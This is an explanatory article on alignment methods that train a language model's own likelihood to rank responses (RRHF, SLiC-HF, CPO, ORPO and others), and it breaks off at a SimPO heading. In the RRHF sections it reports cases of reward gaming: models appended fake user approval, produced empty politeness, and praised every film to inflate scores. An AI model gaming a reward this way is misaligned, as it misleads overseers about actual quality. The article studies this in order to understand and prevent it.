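# Using a language model's own output likelihood as an implicit reward in ranking-based alignment

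## Background: response likelihood, preferences and reward

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for pieces of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will read them. This further training is called alignment. In much of it, people or another AI system rank several answers to the same question, and developers must then use the ranking to change what the model writes.

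The standard way to make that change uses a second network, the reward model, which learns to score the quality of answers. The methods described here don't use a reward model during the training run. They compute an answer's score from the probabilities of the language model being trained, and adjust that model until better answers score higher than worse ones. This score is called an implicit reward. Using it makes training much simpler, but a language model's probabilities start out as estimates of which text comes next, not of how good the text is.

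### How a response gets a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of the whole response follows from the chain rule, as Xiao and Zhu set out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026): multiply together the probability of each token given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens,

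$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a system's rule for choosing its next action. Here the policy is the language model. The product on the right is the response likelihood.

If a model gives the first token of a three-token response a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.8 given the first two, the response likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. In practice, programmers work with logarithms because the likelihood of a response several hundred tokens long is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are -0.69, -0.92 and -0.22, which add up to a summed log probability of -1.83. Dividing by the three tokens gives an average log probability of -0.61. Log probabilities are negative unless the probability is 1, and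 for both the sum and the average, a value closer to zero means a more probable response.

The sum and the average can rank the same responses differently. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so the sum tends to fall as a response gets longer. This creates a length bias, which several methods try to correct by averaging. The average corresponds to a typical probability per token, the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.54 for the three tokens in the example). It is not strictly the probability of anything, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note when they adopt it in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

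A model can score a response it did not write. Software runs the prompt and the finished response through the network in one pass and reads off the probability of each token in the response. The same method can therefore score answers by people, by the model itself and by other models. The score measures how probable that exact sequence of tokens is under the model, given the prompt. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording will usually get different likelihoods, and a familiar error may well get a higher likelihood than a correct answer that is less familiar.

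### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to raise the likelihood of the examples. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative summed log probability:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The loss for the three-token response is 1.83, and it would reach zero only if the model gave that response a probability of one. The loss usually leaves out prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions.

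SFT needs someone to supply good responses for the model to copy. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI project whose method most later work starts from, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations from hired labelers. But good demonstrations are hard to write, and Xiao and Zhu point out that people often recognize the behavior they want more easily than they can produce it. SFT also has no way to use bad answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with preference training, which works on the whole response and includes examples of what to avoid.

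### Preference pairs and the reward model

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Rankings of more than two responses can be split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

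Labels of this sort are noisy. The labelers who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A method that learns from them therefore needs some account of how quality produces a preference only part of the time, and the usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and that item $i$ wins against item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the chance that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ becomes

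$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and the reward has no natural zero. The formula also puts all the responses to a prompt on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation of how people choose, which seems reasonable.

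A reward model is a network that supplies the numbers $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and putting in its place a small layer that outputs one number for the whole response. They then train it with a ranking loss, a loss that depends on whether better responses score above worse ones:

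$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. After training on pairs, the reward model can score any single response, including one that no labeler has seen.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, a further stage, reinforcement learning, uses it to shift the language model's probabilities toward responses that score higher. Together the stages make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the language model. In each round, the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected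 responses more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses less so. The expected reward comes from another network, the value model, which predicts it from the unfinished response.

Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A language model that trains against it for long enough can arrive at responses that score well and are not good. This is over-optimization: the trained score rises while real quality falls. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and compute how far the log probability of each response has risen above the reference model's figure:

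$$d(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Training then maximizes the average of $r(x, y) - \beta\, d(x, y)$ over responses from the current model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the three-token response a likelihood of 0.04 and the trained model gives it 0.16. The likelihood has quadrupled, so $d(x, y) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses about 0.14 points of reward. The standard pipeline therefore already uses likelihood, but to penalize drift from the reference model rather than to measure quality.

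Xiao and Zhu count four networks that an implementation of this pipeline has to build.

| Network | Job during reinforcement learning | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; the model that developers will release | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward to come from an unfinished response | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores the finished response | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the comparison probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

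All four networks normally have to be in memory at once, because the policy generates new responses throughout training and their rewards and reference probabilities cannot be computed in advance. At seven billion parameters per network and two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes, and training needs more memory for the two networks it updates. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of six billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion. To save memory, some implementations replace the value model with a small additional output on the policy. PPO also has many settings that need tuning. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives both memory and tuning as its reasons for seeking a simpler method.

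Few leading developers still use the three-stage recipe in its plain form. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes pipelines with many more steps, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check and training a single model to match several specialist models. These pipelines still include learning from preferences, and its four-network version is still the baseline for understanding the simpler methods.

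### Putting the likelihood in the place of the reward

The simplification starts from the ranking loss of the reward model. That loss needs a number for each response, and nothing in it says where the number must come from. The language model already computes one. Replace $r(x,y)$ by the summed log probability, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) = -\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

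The second form follows from the definition of $\sigma$. It shows that the substitution assumes a response's hidden strength in the Bradley-Terry model is its likelihood.

Suppose labelers prefer the three-token response, which has a likelihood of 0.16, to another response with a likelihood of 0.30. If we treat these likelihoods as a prediction of the labelers' choice, the predicted chance that they choose the three-token response is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 35%, and the loss is 1.06. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. If the likelihoods are 0.22 and 0.20 after some updates, the predicted chance rises to 52% and the loss falls to 0.65.

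After a separate reward model has been trained to rank responses, it still has to be used to train the generator. Here the scorer and the generator are the same network. Raising a response's score means raising the probability of generating it, so fitting the ranking directly changes what the model will produce. Yuan and colleagues describe their trained model as both a language model for generation and a reward model for scoring. When the responses and their ranking are prepared beforehand, training needs only one network in memory.

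Actual methods vary this scheme. Some use the average log probability, some use a different ranking loss, and many add an SFT loss on the best response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known related method, scores a response by how much its likelihood has risen relative to a reference model, so it keeps a second network. Gorbatovski and colleagues group these methods as direct alignment algorithms, which replace the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single step but usually keep an SFT stage before it. Some projects still use a reward model to label data. Yuan and colleagues, for example, accept rankings from either people or a reward model.

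### Outside labels and self-labels

In everything described so far, the ranking of responses came from a person or another system rather than from the model's likelihood, and training adjusted the model's probabilities to match. These rankings are outside labels, meaning that the model being trained does not supply them. They need not come from humans. Lambert reports that most popular preference datasets now contain a strong AI model's judgments of other models' outputs.

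The likelihood can also supply the ranking itself. The model scores its own candidate responses, and training treats the highest-scoring one as if a judge had preferred it. Using these self-labels resembles an older method, self-training, which Xiao and Zhu trace to 1990s work on distinguishing the senses of a word. Researchers trained a classifier on a small labeled set, used it to label new data, and trained it again on the result.

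For the pair with likelihoods of 0.16 and 0.30, an outside label could favor the less likely response, and training then reversed the model's order. When the model's own likelihoods supply the label, the response at 0.30 always wins. The loss starts at 0.43, lower than before because the label matches the model's order, and every update widens the existing gap. The ranking loss and its code can be identical in both cases, but the self-label adds no information to the model's probabilities.

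Outside labels and self-labels carry different risks. Outside labels can be wrong or one-sided, and a model that fits them closely learns their faults. Lambert notes that AI judges tend to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own. The fitted likelihood may also match the training pairs but score new responses wrongly. However, the labels are separate from the model, so developers can inspect them, collect better ones and measure how far the fitted score departs from them. With self-labels, a confident mistake gets a high score, training makes it more probable, and the next round of labels favors it even more strongly. The loss shows no disagreement that would reveal the problem, so detecting it requires a check from outside the training loop.

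Some procedures fall between the two. A developer can first fit a model's likelihood to human preferences and then use that likelihood to label new pairs of responses. These labels reflect human judgement indirectly, and their usefulness depends on how well the fitted likelihood ranks responses that no person has compared.

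## Ranking with a hinge loss: from summarization to RRHF and SLiC-HF

Researchers in automatic summarization were training a model's likelihood to rank outputs before anyone applied the idea to human preferences. Developers usually trained summarizers by SFT on one human-written reference summary per article. This makes the reference more probable but gives the model no direct information about which of two other summaries is better. That information matters during generation because most summarizers used beam search, which keeps several unfinished summaries going at once and returns the finished one with the highest likelihood, usually after an adjustment for length. The search can therefore return a worse summary when likelihood doesn't track quality.

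In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They generated candidate summaries of news articles with BART, a standard pretrained model, and picked the best and worst candidate for each article using ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability in 54.80% of cases, little better than chance.

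Their remedy was to generate 16 candidates per article, sort them by ROUGE and train the model until its own scores fell in the same order. If $S_1$ is the best candidate and $S_{16}$ the worst, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big),$$

where $f(S)$ is the summed log probability divided by a power of the summary's length. This is a hinge loss. Each term is zero when the better candidate leads by at least the target margin, here $(j-i)\lambda$, and grows in a straight line as the lead falls short. The margin widens with the distance in rank, so the loss asks the first candidate to lead the sixteenth by fifteen times as much as it leads the second.

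After training, the model ordered 79.63% of the pairs correctly. On a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its ROUGE score for single words rose from 44.29 to 47.78. The effect of better ranking is more direct in wider searches. When Liu and colleagues let beam search keep 100 candidates instead of 4, BART's score fell to 42.79, because the larger pool gave it more chances to choose a bad summary, while the retrained model's score rose to 48.23. Ranking also removed an error that BART had learned from the dataset, where some reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web page. BART included the phrase in 96 of its test summaries. The retrained model never produced it, probably because candidates with the phrase had rarely ranked high.

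Later in 2022, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) described a similar method from Google, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. They ranked candidates by how closely the model's internal vectors for short runs of tokens in each candidate matched those for the reference text. This ranking uses the model's own representations, but it compares candidates with a separate reference and doesn't use likelihood, so the labels carry information that the model's probabilities lack. Ranking by ROUGE instead gave almost the same improvement.

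The SLiC experiments also compared four losses on summarization. A hinge loss on randomly drawn pairs, with one fixed margin, raised the average ROUGE score by 4.27% over SFT alone. Tying the margin to the similarity gap gave a 3.63% gain, ranking the whole list gave 3.49%, and maximizing expected similarity directly gave 3.47%. These differences are small, but they suggest that the order of the candidates holds most of the usable information and that the exact similarity scores add little.

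Both projects added an SFT loss on the reference summary to the ranking loss, but they got different results when they left it out. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them. The ranking loss compares only whole summaries, so a model can rank them correctly even if its token probabilities no longer produce fluent text. In the SLiC experiments, training without the SFT loss kept about 85% of the gain. The two projects used different scores and margins, which may explain the disagreement.

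### RRHF step by step

In 2023 two groups replaced the reference summary with human preferences. One group, Yuan and colleagues, developed RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), which borrows its ranking loss from BRIO.

1. Collect $k$ responses to each prompt. They can come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and bad responses are as usable as good ones.
2. Obtain a reward $r_i$ for each response from outside, either from human judges or from a reward model. Only the order of the rewards matters from here on.
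3. Run each response through the model in training and compute its average log probability, $p_i$, which offsets the length bias of the sum.
4. For every pair in which response $i$ has the lower reward, add $\max(0, p_i - p_j)$ to the loss.
5. Add an SFT loss on the response with the highest reward.

The total loss for a prompt is

$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

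A reward model might rank three responses to the same prompt in the order A, B, C, while the language model initially scores B highest.

| Response | Outside reward | Average log probability | Push from the ranking loss | Score after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | -1.2 | Up, from two pairs | -1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | -0.8 | Down, from one pair | -0.9 |
| C | -0.5 | -1.0 | Down, from one pair | -1.1 |

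B should score below A but scores 0.4 above it, which adds 0.4 to the ranking loss. C scores 0.2 above A and adds 0.2. C already scores below B, so that pair adds nothing, and the total is 0.6. To reduce the loss, training raises A and lowers B and C. Suppose an update moves each score by 0.1 for every misordered pair that includes it, so A rises by 0.2 and B and C fall by 0.1 each. The last column shows the new scores. The loss is now 0.1, because B still scores 0.1 above A. A second update by the same rule brings A to -0.9 and B to -1.0. The model's order then matches the reward model's, and the ranking loss is zero.

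At that point the ranking loss stops acting on these responses. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is zero for a pair in the right order and constant for a pair in the wrong order, however large the error. By contrast, the gradient of the logistic loss used for reward models is still at 45% of its maximum at a lead of 0.2, and it shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

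The likelihood term keeps raising A's probability even after the order is right. If A has ten tokens, this term adds 12 to the loss at the start. It also breaks ties, which the ranking loss can't do without a margin because it is zero even when all three responses score the same. Real training can't set the three scores separately, as this example does, because they all come from the same weights. A change that raises A's score may also raise B's.

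Yuan and colleagues left out BRIO's margin because they got good results without it and found it slow to tune. They also tried giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times the weight of the likelihood term, as Liu and colleagues had suggested, but this gave worse results in their first experiments. The final version weights the two terms equally, and the method adds about 30 lines to ordinary SFT code.

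### SLiC-HF and the target margin

The other 2023 method kept the margin. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, a follow-up to SLiC by a largely overlapping team at Google, used the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

The scores here are summed log probabilities, with no correction for length. The margin $\delta$ is 1.0, so the first term of the loss stays positive until the preferred response $y_w$ is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected response $y_l$. If $y_w$ has a likelihood of 0.16 and $y_l$ has 0.30, the term is 1.63. At 0.22 and 0.20, $y_w$ is already more likely, but the term is still 0.90. It reaches zero at about 0.30 and 0.11.

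The last term is again an SFT loss, on either the original training summary or the best-ranked candidate. It serves the same purpose as a KL penalty, which had worked about equally well in the SLiC experiments, but it doesn't need a reference model.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later revived the hinge loss, combining it with average log probability and dropping the likelihood term. As the model learned, more pairs cleared the margin and stopped contributing to training, from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. RePO still matched SimPO, which uses a logistic loss. Raising the margin improved the answers at first, then made them worse even though the trained scores moved further apart. Wu and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization. A hinge therefore limits how far training pushes a pair apart, but only if the margin is modest.

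The four methods use much the same loss and differ mainly in where the ranking comes from.

| Method | What ranks the candidates | Score | Margin | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | ROUGE, or another automatic measure of similarity to the reference | Summed log probability divided by a power of length | Grows with distance in rank | SFT loss on the reference |
| SLiC | Similarity to the reference in the model's internal vectors | Summed log probability | Fixed | SFT loss on the reference, or a KL penalty |
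| RRHF | People, a reward model or another language model | Average log probability | None | SFT loss on the best response |
| SLiC-HF | People, or a model trained on their choices | Summed log probability | Fixed at 1.0 | SFT loss on the reference or best candidate |

SLiC-HF comes in two versions. The direct version trains on pairs that people have already compared, even if other models wrote them. The sample-and-rank version generates eight new candidates per prompt from the SFT model and orders them with a ranking model, a network that takes two summaries as input and picks the better one. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons. Their ranking model matched the human choice on 73.23% of held-out pairs, compared with 71.34% for a conventional reward model.

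The team used that same ranking model to measure progress. It ranked the SFT model's summaries above the references 45% of the time. This rose to 65% with more SFT on the best of eight candidates, 83% with the direct version of SLiC-HF, and 86% with sample-and-rank. The last figure is somewhat circular because the ranking model had also supplied the training labels. Human judges gave more independent support. They compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the sample-and-rank one 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the SFT and further-SFT summaries 5% each.

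Zhao and colleagues also compared their 770-million-parameter model with an earlier six-billion-parameter summarizer that OpenAI had trained with PPO. Judges preferred the SLiC-HF summaries by 66% to 34%, but those summaries were also longer, averaging 37 words against 33, and the two systems were about equal when the comparison accounted for length. In the direct version, summaries kept getting longer as training went on, even while the loss fell as expected, so the team had to use the ranking model to choose a stopping point. They suspect this happened because other models had written the training pairs, which differed from anything their own model would produce.

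### The RRHF experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people marked the better of two possible replies in each conversation. They started from three seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The main one was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. For each prompt, they sampled four new responses and added the two from the dataset, making six responses and 15 pairs. A public reward model trained on the same human choices ranked the six responses.

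That reward model also scored the finished systems on test prompts. The scores below therefore measure how well each method optimized the reward model, which is not quite the same as answer quality. Higher scores are better, and the zero point has no meaning.

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Responses that people preferred in the dataset | -1.24 |
| Alpaca before training | -1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | -1.03 |
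| Alpaca with RRHF, candidates from diverse beam search | -1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, candidates from top-p sampling | -0.96 |

RRHF equalled PPO when its candidates came from diverse beam search, a form of beam search that makes the candidates differ from one another. It did slightly better with top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the more probable ones and resembles how the PPO run drew its samples. RRHF also beat PPO when training started from the other two models, by 0.28 points for plain LLaMA and 0.06 for a version of Alpaca with extra SFT.

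Human judges showed no clear preference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons, they preferred RRHF's answer 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and called 48 ties. Yuan and colleagues count this as a win for RRHF, which is too generous, especially since two judges agreed on only 58% of the pairs they both rated. RRHF clearly beat the responses that people had preferred in the dataset, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses. A fair conclusion is that RRHF, though much simpler, did about as well as PPO on this dataset with small models from 2023.

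To separate the effect of ranking from that of SFT on good responses, Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss from a run that used ordinary beam search. The reward dropped from -1.03 to -1.14. Since Alpaca started at -1.18, SFT on the best response supplied about a quarter of the improvement and the ranking supplied the rest. This fits the SLiC-HF result, where more SFT on the best candidates also fell well short of ranking.

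RRHF training also made the model's likelihood a better predictor of human preferences. On held-out pairs from the human preference data, Alpaca gave the preferred response the higher average log probability only 45.13% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. After RRHF, the figure was 61.75%. The reward model that supplied the rankings scored 68.49%, so the language model learned much, but not all, of the reward model's ability to predict preferences. PPO improved the model's answers about as much as RRHF did but left accuracy at 46.03%, which shows that a model can learn to write better answers without its likelihood becoming a usable score for responses it didn't write.

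The ranker can also be a general-purpose chatbot. Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT grade five responses per prompt for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, then trained Alpaca on the resulting ranking. On 80 test questions, the new model, Wombat, scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567, but it lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669.

RRHF and SLiC-HF have not ranked near the top in later work. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested both on a newer 7B model, and their own method won about twice as many comparisons on one chat benchmark. However, such rankings depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a substantially different order after re-scoring a set of models from the SimPO study with a newer judge.

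### Learning the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a model without training it. The model generates $n$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is returned. This works well but multiplies the computation needed for each answer by $n$. Yuan and colleagues noticed that a model trained with RRHF, which generates only one answer, earned a reward close to the average reward of the best candidate for each prompt in its training data, so its reward could be predicted from that data.

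| Training candidates | Average reward of all candidates | Average reward of the best candidate | Reward of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's two responses only | -1.50 | -1.28 | -1.31 |
| LLaMA's samples and the dataset's | -2.18 | -1.27 | -1.34 |
| Alpaca's samples and the dataset's, round 1 | -1.30 | -0.95 | -1.02 |
| Round 2, sampling from the round 1 model | -1.13 | -0.77 | -0.96 |
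| Round 3, sampling from the round 2 model | -1.05 | -0.65 | -0.94 |

The RRHF paper calls its method a "best-of-n learner" because it samples and scores several responses during training, so that the trained model can roughly match the best-of-n result with a single response. For comparison, choosing the best of four responses from Alpaca without RRHF training gave a reward score of -0.97.

The candidate responses also limit the method, because ranking can train a model to prefer the best response in a set but can't supply a better one. All three starting models ended at -1.31 when they had only the dataset's two responses to learn from, so the candidates mattered more than the model.

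Sampling again from the improved model can raise the ceiling, but the lower rows of the table show that it works less well each time. Between rounds 1 and 3, the best candidates improved by 0.30 points while the trained model improved by only 0.08, so the gap between them grew from 0.07 to 0.29. Part of the reason is that models trained on fresh samples learned a way to raise their scores without improving their answers. They tended to continue the conversation past their own answer, asking whether the response had been harmless and helpful and then writing the user's enthusiastic yes. Yuan and colleagues cut these additions from the test answers, and without the cut the scores stayed close to those of the best candidates. Some of the apparent progress in the training data therefore came from the additions rather than from better answers. The second round still brought a modest real gain,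 as judges preferred its answers to those of the first round in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties.

### Fresh samples and an exploited reward model

In the runs described so far, sampling ended before training began. Yuan and colleagues also tried online training, in which the model generates new candidates as it learns. They refreshed the sampling model every 32 updates and had the reward model score each new batch. This removes the hinge loss's stopping point. With a fixed set of responses, the model eventually learns the right order and the hinge loss stops changing it. Each refresh brings new responses, and the reward model always ranks one of them first, so the loss can keep changing the model.

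The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with -1.03 in the offline run. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model, GPT-2, went from about 15 to 63.78. An increase that large means the answers no longer resembled normal text. When Yuan and colleagues read them, they found friendly but empty messages in which the model thanked the user, said it was glad to have helped and offered more help.

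This was over-optimization of a separate reward model. The reward model gave high scores to empty politeness, and RRHF, as designed, made the high-scoring responses more probable. RRHF never used the language model's own likelihood to decide which responses were better.

Subtracting a small KL penalty from each reward, the standard restraint, worked. The online run reached a reward score of -0.86 at a perplexity of 19.76, which was better than PPO and better than offline RRHF with the same sampling method. But it lost most of RRHF's advantages. It needed a reward model and a reference model alongside the model in training, added another setting to tune, and took about 30 hours, compared with four to six for offline training.

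Perplexity revealed the problem in that case, but it doesn't always. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the outside reward. Without a KL penalty, online RRHF raised the average reward from 0.539 to 0.990, close to the maximum of 1. The model had learned to call every film great and recommend it to anyone, regardless of how the review began. Those sentences read naturally, so perplexity stayed low, at 32 compared with 35 before RRHF.

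## Logistic ranking without a reference model: CPO, ORPO and SimPO

Unlike the hinge losses in RRHF and SLiC-HF, the logistic loss that developers use to train reward models always has a nonzero gradient, even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. In 2024, three groups applied this loss to the trained model's own likelihood, producing Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). All three groups wanted a simpler method than DPO, which uses the same logistic loss but needs a reference model.

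Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the summed log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ their average log probabilities. With the superscript "ref" for the reference model's figures, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[(s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}) - (s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}})]\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in score counts. The other three losses need only the trained model:

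$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l)\big) - s_w$$

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -a_w - \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l), \qquad o = \log \frac{e^{a}}{1 - e^{a}}$$

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

CPO keeps DPO's summed scores, removes the reference model and adds a likelihood term. ORPO averages over length, replaces probabilities with odds, and adds the ranking loss to the SFT loss as a correction. SimPO also averages over length, but it adds a target margin $\gamma$ and has no likelihood term.

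### CPO: DPO with the reference cancelled

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. SFT trains a model to copy human reference translations, so the quality of the references limits the quality of the model, and many of the references were poor. When two automatic quality estimators compared the references with translations into English by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model, one scored ALMA's version higher in 73% of cases and the other in 60%.

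The team therefore built preference pairs without assuming that the human translation was best. For each source sentence, they took the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, and scored each with the average of the two estimators. They used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the third. The preference labels come from outside ALMA, even though it wrote some of the candidates.

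CPO's ranking term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The reference's two log probabilities cancel, so the second network is no longer needed. Xu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss for an ideal reference that exactly matches the distribution of preferred translations. This gives CPO only limited support, because DPO normally uses the starting model as its reference and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The likelihood term comes from requiring the model to stay close to the preferred data.

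Training used about 22,000 sentence pairs and changed only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model. The scores below come from KIWI-XXL, one of the two estimators, and are averaged over five languages in each direction.

| System | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
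| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 82.60 |

KIWI-XXL had also helped choose the training labels, so the model might only have learned to produce translations that KIWI-XXL scores highly. To check this, Xu and colleagues retrained the model with labels from the other estimator alone, and its translations from English still scored 85.43 on KIWI-XXL. Bilingual speakers then rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. They scored the CPO version higher about 38% of the time and the original ALMA version higher 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. The improvement therefore looks real, but smaller than the table suggests.

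The comparison with DPO is harder to interpret because CPO had a likelihood term that DPO lacked. Adding one to DPO also improved it significantly, so at least some of CPO's lead comes from that term rather than from removing the reference model.

The rejected translations also mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translations that had words randomly deleted or swapped, the score for translation from English fell to 83.13. Pairs seem to be most useful when the rejected response is plausible but has a real flaw, because a model that already avoids scrambled sentences has little to learn from them.

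### ORPO: ranking during supervised fine-tuning

DPO and CPO both start from a model that has already been through SFT. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) merged SFT and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne had noticed that SFT on preferred answers alone also made the rejected answers more probable, so they added a mild penalty on rejected answers during SFT. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that ORPO resembles CPO in having an SFT term and no reference model, but differs in its length averaging and its use of odds.

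The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. ORPO applies this formula to $e^{a}$, the typical probability per token. If a preferred response has an average log probability of -0.9 and a rejected one has -1.1, their per-token probabilities are 0.407 and 0.333, and their odds are 0.685 and 0.499. The log odds differ by 0.317, while the average log probabilities differ by 0.2. The ranking term before weighting is 0.547.

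The odds in ORPO differ noticeably from probabilities only because ORPO averages the log-likelihood over tokens. Without averaging, the likelihood of a response several hundred tokens long is so close to zero that dividing it by one minus itself has almost no effect.

Using odds instead of probabilities multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by $1/(1 - e^{a})$, which is 1.69 for the preferred response in the example and 1.50 for the rejected one. This factor is close to 1 for improbable responses and grows as the per-token probability approaches 1, so ORPO gives more weight to whichever response already has the higher per-token probability. Hong and colleagues describe the opposite effect, saying that the factor strengthens the update when a response is improbable.

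For their main models, Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25, which leaves SFT as the larger part of the loss. They trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-graded answers, and tested on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with its own. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

A Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO reached 12.20%, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr, which was trained from the same base with SFT and then DPO. The gap was much wider on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, where ORPO reached 6.35% and SFT followed by DPO reached 0.78%. When the team used SFT and DPO on Llama 2, the outputs were too poor to evaluate. The team takes this as evidence for ORPO's efficiency, but it is at least as likely that their DPO runs were badly configured, in which case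 the Phi-2 comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better.

### SimPO and the weight in its gradient

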